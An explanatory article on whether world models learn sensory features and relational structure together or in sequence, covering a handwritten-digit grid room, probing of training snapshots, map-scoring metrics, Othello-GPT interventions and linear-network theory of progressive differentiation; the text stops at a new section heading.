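# Whether world models learn sensory features and relational structure together or in sequence

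## What features, relational structure and order of learning mean

A world model is a learned internal model that represents the state of an environment and predicts how that state changes, usually in response to an agent's actions. Engineers build world models for robots, driving systems and game-playing programs, and neuroscientists use the same idea to explain how animals navigate. The idea is older than deep learning. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), traces it to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a separate module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

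A world model has to learn what its inputs look like and how the things those inputs represent are related. Asking whether it learns the two together or in sequence is ambiguous, because "together" can mean that one training procedure covers both, that the network learns both at the same time, or that it stores both in the same part of the network.

### A room of handwritten digits

In *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning*, Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues (2026) built a room as a 4 by 4 grid of cells. Each cell shows a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images. There are only four digit classes, so each class appears in four cells. They draw a new image at every visit, so a cell assigned the digit 3 shows a different 3 each time the agent returns. The agent moves up, down, left or right at random, and stays put when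 it walks into a wall. The learner receives the sequence of images and moves, but not the agent's position or a list of which cells adjoin.

The two parts of a world model that matter most here are the encoder and the transition model, or predictor. The encoder turns a raw observation *o* into an internal representation, *z* = enc(*o*). The transition model takes that representation and an action *a* and predicts the next representation, *z*′ = pred(*z*, *a*). *RAE-NWM* (2026), a paper on visual navigation, defines a world model as these two parts alone. Many systems add a module that predicts reward, and some add a decoder that turns representations back into images, though Zidan and colleagues treat the decoder as optional. The encoder can compress observations heavily. In a well-known system by Ha and Schmidhuber, it reduced each 64 by 64 video frame to 32 numbers.

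An input feature, or sensory feature, is a property of a single observation that the network represents, such as "this is a 3" or "this stroke is curved". Relational structure is how states or objects are connected, regardless of what they look like. It includes which cells border each other and which move leads from one to another. Replacing the digits in a room with letters leaves the room's structure unchanged, while adding an inner wall changes the structure without changing the digits.

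A usable map of the room records both the layout of the grid and which digit is in each cell. *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, an influential model of the hippocampus (the brain region most closely tied to maps and memory), represents these separately. It has one code for the transition rules of the graph, another for sensory content, and a third that binds the two in the current environment. A learner could know that it is in some 4 by 4 grid long before it knows where the 3s are.

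### Why each seems to need the other

Different places that produce the same observation are aliased, and this room is badly aliased. In the long run, a random walk here visits all sixteen cells equally often, so locating the agent takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information. Recognising the digit perfectly supplies 2 of these bits and leaves four candidate cells. The other 2 bits are not in the image, so the learner has to get them from its route, using a map of how the cells connect. Suppose that stepping right from one 3 leads to a 7, while stepping right from another 3 leads to a 1. A learner that knows this can tell after one step which 3 it left. If the neighbours also match, it needs more steps.

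The map needs stable symbols. To learn that a 7 lies to the right of a certain 3, the learner has to treat the 3 it sees today and the 3 it saw yesterday as the same thing. If the encoder assigned codes to images at random, the sequence of codes would contain no regularities for a transition model to learn. Nikzad and colleagues write that the model must turn variable images into stable discrete tokens before the agent's movements can resolve the remaining ambiguity.

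That argument rests on what the task requires, not on measurements from training, and it is a bit too strong because the symbols need not be perfect. An encoder that reads nine digits in ten correctly will get both ends of a step right about 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), which is plenty for learning which digits follow which. Even at five in ten, it will get both ends right in a quarter of the steps. The system can therefore learn a rough map from rough features, then use the map to improve them. If a scrawl could be a 1 or a 7 and the map predicts a 7 in that cell, the system can use the mismatch to adjust the encoder. Nikzad and colleagues designed their system to feed the map's error back into the encoder in this way. The dependence runs in both directions, but it is stronger for the map. An encoder can learn to sort digits without any map, by grouping similar images, whereas this particular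 map can't be learned until the encoder can at least roughly tell the digits apart.

### Models that start with tokens

The digit room copies an earlier one by George, Rikhye and colleagues (2021), in *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps*. Their learner received a ready-made symbol in each cell instead of a picture, so the recognition half of the problem was already solved. Similarly, a text model receives its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so it never has to learn that two differently written 3s are both 3s.

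*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers a useful test for what a network learns about single inputs. Under its definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, can read a simplified state of the world off the network's internal activity. This definition covers states but not the effects of actions, so it requires less than a full world model. The model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function could read the same state off the input. A token's identity fails this test because it is the input.

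Taken strictly, the test rules out much more. Programs commonly represent a token as a list of zeros with a single one marking its place in the vocabulary. Any property of that token alone, such as being plural, is then a linear function of the input, because one can assign a weight to every entry in the vocabulary. No property of a single token would ever count as learned. This seems too strict, because a network can make such properties easier to generalise. If it gives "dogs" and "cats" similar representations, a probe (a simple classifier trained to read a property off internal activity) can recognise plurals that were absent from its own training examples, which it could not do from the list of zeros.

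In a text model, it is reasonable to count a word's identity as an input feature, along with properties the word carries by itself, such as its dictionary form and its inflection. Grammar, meaning the links between words, is the relational structure. Input features may become harder to read from the network as training continues. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) probed snapshots saved during the training of two language models, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and found that a word's dictionary form was easier to read from early snapshots than from the finished models. In Pythia, inflection stayed easy to read throughout training.

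Unlike text models, speech models must first find out which stretches of a continuous signal are the units worth tracking, as de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*. The difference is roughly that between the digit room with images and the one with symbols. A text model has most of its features from the start, so when it learns short word patterns before long-range grammar, that is an order *within* structure and tells us rather little about whether features precede structure.

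### Schedule, timing and depth

Engineers choose the training schedule. In joint training, they use the prediction error to update the encoder and the transition model at the same time. In staged training, they train one part first and then the other, often freezing the first. *Latent-Foresight* (2026), a paper on forecasting from video, notes that in a two-stage pipeline the representation stays fixed while the predictor learns, so it cannot adapt to improve the predictions. Joint training removes that restriction but risks collapse, in which the encoder gives all inputs nearly the same representation and prediction becomes trivial.

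Some training schedules fall between joint and sequential learning. *SJEPA* (2026) keeps the encoder fixed while searching for a compact law of motion, then keeps the form of the law roughly fixed while adjusting the encoder, and repeats. *Learning Macroscopic Dynamics without Reconstructing Microscopic States* (2026) similarly alternates within every training epoch, with one pass of updates for the encoder and one for the transition model.

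Papers' descriptions of their work are a poor guide to the order in which their models learn. Nikzad and colleagues have "end-to-end" in their title, yet they train the encoder alone, then the encoder and map jointly, then the map with the encoder frozen. Even in the joint phase, they gradually raise the weight on the map's error so that the visual codes can settle first. In *Structure Abstraction and Generalization in a Hippocampal-Entorhinal Inspired World Model*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ask how a model can learn sensory content and abstract structure simultaneously, but their model uses a frozen, pretrained visual encoder, and they train the rest in three stages, only the last of which is fully joint.

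The order of emergence is the order in which features and relational structure become measurable during training, as distinct from the training schedule. Staged training can force an order. If the encoder is trained first and then frozen, its features necessarily come first. Joint training leaves the order open, so features and structure may emerge together or one after the other.

In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) trained an image encoder and a text encoder end to end to match pictures with captions such as "3 is on the left of 7". Each picture was a row of ten pixels containing one or two objects. The network learned in three clear phases. It first came to recognise single objects in new positions, then familiar pairs in new arrangements. Its accuracy on pairs it had never seen in training improved only after that.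 The training loss jumped near the boundary between the first two phases, and the researchers could not explain why.

This result is limited evidence that features are learned first, because the test itself creates some of the sequence. To pick the right caption for a pair, the network has to identify both objects and their order, so the pair score can hardly rise before the single-object score. The network also isn't a world model in the full sense, because it doesn't predict what happens next. The result does show that a single joint objective can produce learning in distinct steps.

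The third meaning of "order" is depth, a layer's position in the stack through which a network processes its input. Two recent results show that three things people might expect of this stack do not always occur together: early layers hold simple features, late layers hold abstract structure, and training develops the layers from first to last.

In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained transformers, the network design behind most language models, to predict the last symbol of sentences from an artificial grammar. The networks first used statistics of neighbouring pairs and triples of symbols, and learned the grammar's hidden variables later. The order of learning did not match the order of the layers, because in the trained network the most abstract information was in the middle layers, and the second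 half of the layers refined the prediction of the last symbol.

de Heer Kloots and colleagues found a sharper mismatch in one of the speech models they trained on Dutch, a second-round HuBERT model, which learns to predict labels derived from an earlier model's internal activity. Scores for speech sounds and syllables were the first to reach their maximum during training. Yet word meaning and syntax peaked in earlier layers than speech sounds did. Someone who read the order of learning off the order of the layers would have got this model backwards.

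Theory doesn't support the bottom-up picture as a general rule either. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, proved that a shallow transformer can learn a certain formal language if training updates the output layer first, then the attention layer beneath it (which selects the relevant inputs), then the output layer again. Updating the attention layer once and then training the output layer fails. These layers are not an encoder and a transition model, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it shows that the later layer sometimes has to be trained first. It is safest to measure across both training time and depth, as Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) did in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* They examined seven language models at eight training snapshots and six depths, and found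 that the profiles differed between models.

### Four candidate answers

With schedule and depth set aside, four answers remain to the question about timing.

*Features first* assumes that a relation needs things to relate. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) give a version of this idea in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, where they divide the problem into forming entities from raw input, keeping those entities separate inside the network, and composing them into new inferences. They divide it by function and make no claim about training time, though it is natural to read an order of learning into the division. De Heer Kloots and colleagues report that some researchers on infant speech do believe in such an order, in which babies acquire the basic units of speech before the combinations.

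*Structure first* is plausible because learners seldom start from nothing. *Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex* (Mark, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2026) cites the group's earlier finding that people transfer knowledge between tasks that have different stimuli and share only the rules linking one state to the next. Similarly, an agent that has explored other 4 by 4 rooms could know that three moves left always end in the left-hand column, whatever the pictures show. The case for structure first is much weaker for a network with no such history, so any evidence for it has to be tied to a specific kind of learner.

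In the weak sense of *together*, a model's grasp of features and of relational structure improves over the same period, which may happen merely because both are slow to learn. In the strong sense, learning each helps the model learn the other, as when it uses its map to correct its reading of a scrawled 7. Learning curves alone cannot distinguish the two, so testing for the strong sense requires an intervention, such as freezing the encoder partway through training.

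*Alternating* means that features and relational structure improve in turns. Crude digit features let the network learn a crude map, the map helps it sharpen the features, and sharper features allow a finer map. The term describes what the network has learned, so an alternating training schedule like SJEPA's is not evidence of alternating gains. These gains are also hard to detect, because snapshots taken too far apart would make features and structure appear to improve together.

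In the digit room the answers lead to different expectations:

| Answer | Expected during training | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Features first | Digit recognition nears its ceiling while knowledge of the map is still at chance | A largely correct map while the network still confuses the digits |
| Structure first | Knowledge of the layout precedes digit recognition; new symbols in a familiar layout come quickly | A familiar layout gives no advantage over a new one |
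| Together (strong reading) | Both improve over the same period, and holding one back slows the other | Freezing a half-trained encoder does the map no harm |
| Alternating | Digit recognition and map knowledge improve in turns | Closely spaced snapshots show both rising smoothly side by side |

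## How to tell when a network has learned a feature or a structure

To choose among the four answers, researchers need to know at least when, during a single training run, the network learned the features and when it learned the structure. They find out by saving the network's weights at regular points in the run and measuring each saved copy in the same way.

### Probes on successive snapshots

Researchers usually measure what a network has learned with a linear probe. In the digit room, a researcher would freeze a snapshot of the network, feed it some recorded walks, and store the activity of one layer at every step. They would then train a probe to predict the digit from that activity and score its accuracy on held-out walks. They could train a second probe on the same activity to predict which of the sixteen cells the agent is in. Repeating this at every snapshot gives one learning curve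 for the digit and another for the agent's position.

These curves need a baseline, because a probe is also trained and can extract a lot from a network that has learned nothing, whose random weights still preserve information about the input. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then tested whether probes could tell if each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time. A small nonlinear probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained copy of the network and 1.7% of the time on the best layer of the trained one. Training therefore accounts for the drop from 26% to 1.7%, which is still large. With linear probes, training reduced the error only from about 27% to about 20%.

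Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. This change alone raised the accuracy of a linear probe from about 75% to 99.6%. A researcher who used linear probes to track black and white during training would have concluded that the network never came to represent the board, so a flat accuracy curve may just mean that the researcher chose the wrong labels.

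### How the threshold can reverse the order

To estimate from a curve when a network learned something, researchers usually pick a threshold and record the first snapshot that reaches it. The two curves below are invented examples for the digit room. One probe predicts whether the current digit is a 3, and the other predicts whether two cells are neighbours. Both yes-or-no tasks are balanced, so chance accuracy is 50%.

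| Training step | Digit probe | Map probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 72% | 56% |
| 3,000 | 77% | 67% |
| 4,000 | 80% | 82% |
| 5,000 | 83% | 91% |
| 8,000 | 91% | 95% |

With a threshold of 70%, the network learns the digit by step 2,000 and the map by step 4,000, so features come first. With a threshold of 90%, it learns the map by step 5,000 and the digit by step 8,000, so structure comes first. Both readings are correct, because the network started on the digits earlier and finished the map earlier. Rescaling each curve to run from its own baseline to its own final value often helps, especially when chance levels differ (25% for four digits, about 6% for sixteen cells), but it doesn't help here because the curves really do cross. The only remedy is to publish the whole curves, or at least the steps at which they reach several thresholds.

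### When accuracy stops moving

One study shows how much results can depend on these choices. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed 37 snapshots of OLMo-2 1B, a language model with openly released checkpoints, taken every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000. Each probe had to distinguish the two sentences in each pair. Two of the properties tested depend on a single word, and two depend on how several words combine. The table also gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only which words occur and does not use the network.

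| Property | Example of the contrast | Words alone | First step at 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral word | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | "excellent" or "terrible" | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral meaning in context | lying "to protect" or "to humiliate" | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Syntax | correct or scrambled word order | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

The word-level properties arrived first and reached their plateaus almost at once, while the multi-word ones climbed over several thousand steps. This is consistent with learning features before structure, but Reblitz-Richardson points out that the order of arrival exactly follows the words-alone column, so it may reflect how easy each set of sentences was. On the first two sets, word counts alone score above the 70% threshold, so crossing it there is weak evidence of learning. The multi-word properties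 would never have crossed an 80% threshold. The step at which a property arrives also varies with how the data are split. Across four random splits, moral meaning in context arrived twice at step 4,000 and twice at step 7,000, and the later step falls after syntax arrived.

A different test gives better evidence that the network combines words. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three kinds of moral sentence and tested it on a fourth, which shared almost none of the contrasting words. On the finished model, the probe scored 85%, against 60% for the word-count classifier. This transfer score passed 70% by step 3,000, 2,000 steps earlier than the ordinary probe did. The network therefore does learn the multi-word property, but the estimate of when it does so depends on the test.

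Another problem with the moral-word probe was that its accuracy reached 94% by step 4,000 and barely changed over the remaining 32,000 steps, so it could not register any later change. Reblitz-Richardson addresses this with a measure called fragility, which keeps the trained probe fixed and adds increasingly strong random noise to the layer's activity. The layer's critical noise is the weakest noise that pushes accuracy below 60%. A high critical noise suggests that the network separates the two classes by a wide margin or encodes the difference redundantly.

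Averaged over layers, critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, while accuracy held steady. Most of that fall was an effect of scale rather than a sign that the representation had become brittle. Noise of a given strength disturbs small activations much more than large ones, and activations in the late layers were about eight times as large as in the early ones. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer at each snapshot to the same size, the decline vanished (13.8 at the start, 15.0 at the end).

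Reblitz-Richardson still recommends unscaled noise for comparisons within one layer. That advice seems too lenient for dating changes during training, because the decline disappeared after rescaling, which implies that activations change size between snapshots too. The best support for fragility comes from a separate experiment that continued training one snapshot on three different texts. The probes scored within a percentage point of each other, but the model trained on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong" tolerated the least noise. Rescaling preserved that ranking but removed about two-thirds of the gap, leaving it barely distinguishable from zero.

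### Testing a feature in a new context

A network can represent a feature in one way in one context and differently in another. A probe fitted to both contexts together may miss this. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure it with red and blue squares and circles. For each colour they take the network's average activity for squares and subtract its average activity for circles. This gives two arrows, *u*(red) and *u*(blue), each pointing from circle to square. The abstraction score is the cosine of the angle between them:

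α = *u*(red) · *u*(blue) / (‖*u*(red)‖ ‖*u*(blue)‖)

A score of 1 means shape has the same direction in both colours, 0 means the two directions are perpendicular, and −1 means they are opposite.

The matching behavioural test is to train a shape probe on red items only and try it on blue ones. Neuroscientists call the result cross-condition generalisation performance. Yang and colleagues show that, if the blue items scatter in a roughly bell-shaped way, the probe's error is about

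Φ(−α ‖*u*(blue)‖ / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the spread of the blue items along the probe's direction. If the centres of the blue squares and blue circles are 4σ apart, the error is about 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5, and 50%, which is pure guessing, at α = 0.

The score uses only averages, so it can equal 1 even when the clouds of squares and circles overlap badly. The formula also resets the probe's cut-off to the midpoint of the blue items, so a probe that keeps its red cut-off can fail even at α = 1 if turning an item blue shifts its activity along the shape direction. The score can rise and then fall within one run, which makes it hard to date when the network learned a feature. Because the score measures how well a feature holds up across contexts, a network with a perfect score for shape may still not have learned which cells are next to each other.

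### Scoring a map

Nikzad and colleagues test whether the model has learned the layout by comparing its learned map with the true one. Their model has several hidden states for each visual symbol, so different cells showing a 3 can have different states. They run the trained model on a new walk, find the most likely sequence of hidden states, and assign each state to the cell where it occurs most often. They then turn transitions between states into edges between cells.

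Precision is the share of learned edges that are real, and recall is the share of real edges that the model learned. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For example, a 4 by 4 grid has 24 edges, 12 horizontal and 12 vertical. A model that finds all 24 and adds 6 false ones has a precision of 24/30, or 0.80, and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.89. Like a probe, this score needs a baseline, because a model that has learned nothing about the grid's layout and joins every cell to every other cell would have 120 edges and still get an F1 of 0.33.

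The result depends heavily on which transitions count as edges. When Nikzad and colleagues counted every transition above a threshold, they included many weak false edges, and precision was only 0.16 to 0.44. They then counted only transitions that made up more than 0.2% of the steps in the most likely path, and F1 rose to between 0.98 and 1.00.

The second method is lenient. An agent on a real walk crosses only real borders, so if the model locates it correctly at each step, the path can't contain a false edge, even if the transition table does. But the model needs a working map to locate the agent among so many identical-looking cells. A high lenient score is therefore good evidence that the model has a usable map, but weak evidence that the whole table is free of false edges. In a run measured at many snapshots, the structure could easily count as learned much earlier under the lenient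 method than under the strict one.

### Methods that need no list of properties

Unlike probes, abstraction scores and map scores, a crosscoder does not require a researcher to decide beforehand what to look for. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied one to a single middle layer in each of two Pythia language models, using 32 snapshots per model.

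A crosscoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild the activity of all the snapshots at once. For each piece of text *x*, it pools the activity from every snapshot into one list of feature activations, *f*(*x*), most of which are zero. Each snapshot θ then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that snapshot's activity from the shared list:

rebuilt activity(θ) = *W*(θ) *f*(*x*) + *b*(θ)

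All snapshots share one dictionary of features, so feature 500 at step 1,000 is the same feature at step 100,000, even if the network now stores it in a different direction. If researchers trained a separate dictionary for each snapshot, they would have to match the features across dictionaries afterwards.

The decoder can also be used to date a feature. Each feature has one column in each snapshot's *W*(θ), and the column's length, or norm, sets how much the feature contributes to rebuilding that snapshot. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and each feature's activation multiplied by this norm. If the early network didn't yet have the feature, a long column at an early snapshot would increase both penalties, so training shrinks it to almost zero. The norm then rises at the snapshots where the feature appears. Ge and colleagues count a feature as present while its norm exceeds 0.3,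 so the threshold problem applies here too.

They also found that the crosscoder occasionally splits one very active feature into two similar ones, which could look on a plot like one feature disappearing as another forms. Relational structure is harder to track because a map may be spread over hundreds of features, none of which is recognisable as a map. A crosscoder is therefore better suited to finding when a network learned the digits than when it learned their layout.

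The local learning coefficient is used to find stages in the training run as a whole, without identifying what the network learns in each. It is based on how much the weights can change without raising the loss much. Around the weights *w*\* that training has reached, there is a set of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of that set shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient (the exact formula has an extra logarithmic factor). With one weight and a loss of *w*², the set is an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With a loss of *w*⁴, which is flatter near its minimum, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that a lower value means a flatter, more degenerate landscape and a less complex model.

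No one can compute this volume for a real network. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated it in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* by moving each snapshot's weights at random, with a pull back toward their starting values, and measuring the average rise in loss. A small rise means a low coefficient. They treated plateaus in the coefficient over training as boundaries between stages.

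In a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights, the curve had five stages, and Hoogland and colleagues needed other tests to find out what happened in each. In the first stage, up to step 900, the model learned to predict each token from the one before it. In the second it learned common short phrases, and in the third and fourth it built a mechanism for continuing sequences that had already appeared in the text. They found no significant change corresponding to the fifth.

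The definition strictly applies only at a minimum of the loss, and a snapshot from the middle of training may not be at one. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) raises the same caveat and likewise uses the estimator throughout training. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates when the pull was strong enough, but they expect to detect only large changes. If a network learned its digits and its map over the same few thousand steps, the curve might well show a single stage.

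### Information that a network does not use

A probe can show that a layer contains information, but it cannot show that the network uses it. This matters for world models because a map hardly counts as a model if the network doesn't use it to make predictions.

The direct test is to change the information inside the network and see how its output changes. In Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues picked a square and changed a middle layer's activity until the probe classified the piece there as the other colour. The next layer partly undid the edit, so they repeated it at each later layer. They then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The edits reduced the average number of errors (illegal moves included plus legal ones missed) from 2.68 to 0.12, and the method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 errors by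 just adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activity.

Smaller networks give the opposite result. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained versions of Othello-GPT with as few as one layer. Linear probes could read the board from the one-layer network nearly as well as from the first layer of a deep one, where accuracy was about 91%. About 95% of the one-layer network's moves were legal, but editing the board information did not steer them. In the eight-layer network, edits worked in the middle layers but not in the last two, where probe accuracy was 99.5%, almost the highest of any layer. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network finishes computing the board state in the middle layers and has already used it by the end.

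A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the researcher may have edited clumsily or the network may have more than one way to reach an answer. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the legal moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, yet editing the board still changed the moves. Researchers made all of these edits to finished networks. To find out when a network starts using a feature or a map, they would have to repeat the edits at every training snapshot. The network could start using it much later than a probe first detects it.

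Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, distrust probes altogether, partly because probes can pick up accidental correlations. They trained seven language models on Othello and looked for a linear mapping from one model's internal activity to another's. In some cases the match was as high as 99%. This shows that the models learned much the same thing, but not necessarily a representation of the board. They had all seen the same games, so they could share the same statistics about which moves tend to follow which. After training on the full set of synthetic games, the models had an error rate below 0.1% when producing one move, but roughly 3% to 6% when producing two in a row.

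### Testing the map through behaviour

Making legal next moves is a poor test of whether a network has learned a map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a version of Connect-4 in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. On a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it doesn't track where the discs are.

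They propose two tests that check predictions further ahead. The *compression* test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two different sequences that lead to the same state. In the digit room, two routes to the same cell should allow the same continuations. The *distinction* test uses sequences that lead to different states, and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are possible from one state but not the other. Neither test needs access to the network's internal activity, but both need the true map and a cut-off for what counts as "allowed" (they used a probability of 1%).

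Transformers trained on turn-by-turn taxi directions in Manhattan predicted legal turns nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases. Yet their compression scores were only 0.05 to 0.50 out of a possible 1. The network trained on random routes had a perfect recall score for distinction but still failed compression half the time. It could tell different places apart but often treated one place as two, depending on the route it had taken there. Learning the map therefore has at least two parts, which a network need not learn at the same time.

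The gaps affected navigation. When the researchers forced the driver to take the network's least likely legal turn 10% of the time, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6% for the network trained on shortest paths. The network trained on random routes was almost unaffected.

In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test what a network relies on when it has little data. They create many small datasets in which the label depends only on the true state, briefly train the network on each one separately, and look at its guesses for new inputs. If the network organises its inputs by state, two inputs in the same state should get the same guess each time, and inputs in different states should often get different ones. This addresses a weakness of probes, which can find several ways of grouping the inputs in the same activity but can't show which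 one the network uses.

A transformer trained on planetary orbits predicted positions accurately, but after training on a small sample of forces it produced a nonsensical law of gravity. In Othello, the networks tended to group together different boards that allowed the same legal next moves.

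## Theory: what models of learning predict about order

Snapshots taken during training can show that one network learned its digits before its map, but not whether another network would do the same. Predicting that requires a theory of what determines the order. The most exact theories describe networks simple enough that their training can be worked out by hand. Others estimate how quickly an ideal statistician could learn from the same data, without modeling a network.

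### Splitting the training data into modes

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer. The input names an item, such as a canary, and the network has to predict the item's properties, such as being able to fly. Each layer just multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so the prediction is

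ŷ = *W*₂*W*₁*x*.

A single matrix could compute anything this network can, but the network's training is more complicated because the correction to each matrix depends on the current values of the other.

When training steps are small and inputs don't overlap, the data affect learning only through a table of how strongly each item goes with each property. Singular value decomposition splits this table into modes. Each mode has a strength *s*, an input pattern *v* that gives every item a position on a scale, and an output pattern *u* that gives every property a weight. In the mode that separates animals from plants, canaries and salmon have positive positions, while oaks and roses have negative ones. "Can move" has a positive weight and "has roots" a negative one. The table is the sum of *s* *u* *v*ᵀ over all the modes.

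If the weights start out small and random, the modes barely interfere with each other, and training reduces to two equations per mode. Let *c* be how strongly the first matrix carries the mode, and *d* how strongly the second one does. Then

τ d*c*/d*t* = *d*(*s* − *cd*)

τ d*d*/d*t* = *c*(*s* − *cd*),

where τ depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. The bracket is the error that remains. Small random weights make *c* and *d* roughly equal at the start, and the equations then keep them equal. The strength of the mode in the whole network, *a* = *cd*, therefore follows

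τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*).

Growth is slow while *a* is tiny, then fast, and levels off as *a* approaches *s*. Solving the equation gives the time needed to get from a starting value *a*₀ to any later value *a*:

*t* = (τ/2*s*) ln[*a*(*s* − *a*₀) / *a*₀(*s* − *a*)].

The logarithm changes slowly, so the time is roughly proportional to 1/*s*. A network learns a mode of twice the strength in about half the time.

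### A hierarchy with strengths 4, 2 and 1

A simple example has eight items: two birds, two fish, two trees and two flowers. Four properties separate the animals from the plants, two separate birds from fish, and another two separate trees from flowers. Each pair also has one property that distinguishes its two members. Each property scores +1 for items on one side of its split, −1 for items on the other, and 0 for items it doesn't apply to. A mode's strength here is proportional to the square root of the number of nonzero entries it accounts for. That number is 32 for the animal–plant split, 8 each for the bird–fish and tree–flower splits, and 2 for the split within each pair, so the strengths are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1.

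With τ = 1 and a starting value of 0.001, the formula gives these times:

| Distinction | Strength | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or plant | 4 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
| Bird or fish, tree or flower | 2 | 1.35 | 1.90 | 2.45 |
| One member of a pair or the other | 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |

The network has nearly finished learning the broadest distinction before it makes visible progress on the next. Saxe and colleagues call this progressive differentiation. Smaller starting weights make the stages more distinct because they lengthen the wait before each rise but not the rise. With a starting value of one millionth, the three halfway times become 1.9, 3.6 and 6.9.

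In a network with a single matrix, each mode follows τ d*b*/d*t* = *s* − *b*, so starting from zero, all modes reach half their final strength at time 0.69, however strong they are. The sequence in the table comes from having two matrices that depend on each other. Saxe and colleagues compared their solution with an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network, which also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and then individual items.

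### Together within a mode, in sequence between modes

The first matrix works somewhat like an encoder, since it determines which items get similar internal representations. The second matrix stores which properties go together. Within a mode, the two sides grow together. They are learned together in the strong sense because the growth of *c* is proportional to *d* and vice versa.

Freezing the first matrix at time 1.5 would show how strong the dependence is. By then the network has learned 98% of the animal–plant mode, so freezing does it little harm. The modes for individual items are only 2% learned. The second matrix can still learn the rest, but these modes would need about 34 more units of time to reach half strength, instead of 2. Freezing an encoder too early therefore mostly harms whatever it had not yet begun to learn.

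Pretraining the first matrix has the opposite effect. If *c* starts at 1 for every mode and *d* starts small as before, the broadest mode reaches half strength at 0.32 and the finest at 0.57. The order is the same, but the gap shrinks from 2.4 units to about 0.25. These figures assume that the modes still don't interfere, but prior knowledge can also couple them, which is why Saxe and colleagues restrict their solution to networks that begin with almost no knowledge.

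The encoder could appear to learn first even if the two matrices learn in perfect lockstep. The distance between items in the hidden layer grows with √*a*, while the correct part of the output grows with *a*, so the hidden layer reaches half its final separation when the output has reached only a quarter of its final value. In the table's example, the animal–plant mode reaches its halfway point at 0.90 in the hidden layer and at 1.04 in the output. A researcher who applied the same 50% threshold to both would conclude that the representation came first, although the two matrices had the same strength throughout.

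The theory also answers the puzzle that the digit room raised, in which the encoder and the map each seem to need the other. Categories have the same problem. To know which items belong to a category, a learner has to know which properties matter, and to know which properties matter, it has to know which items belong. The network escapes the circle by improving both guesses at once. Saxe and colleagues worked out when this succeeds for a category hidden in noise. Suppose that the category covers *K*ₒ of *N*ₒ items and *K*f of *N*f properties. The network can learn it only if

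SNR × *K*ₒ*K*f / √(*N*ₒ*N*f) > 1,

where the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, measures how much more often the properties occur inside the category than outside it. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties scores 1.26, so the network can find it. A category of 30 by 30 scores 0.71 and stays hidden.

### When broad distinctions do not come first

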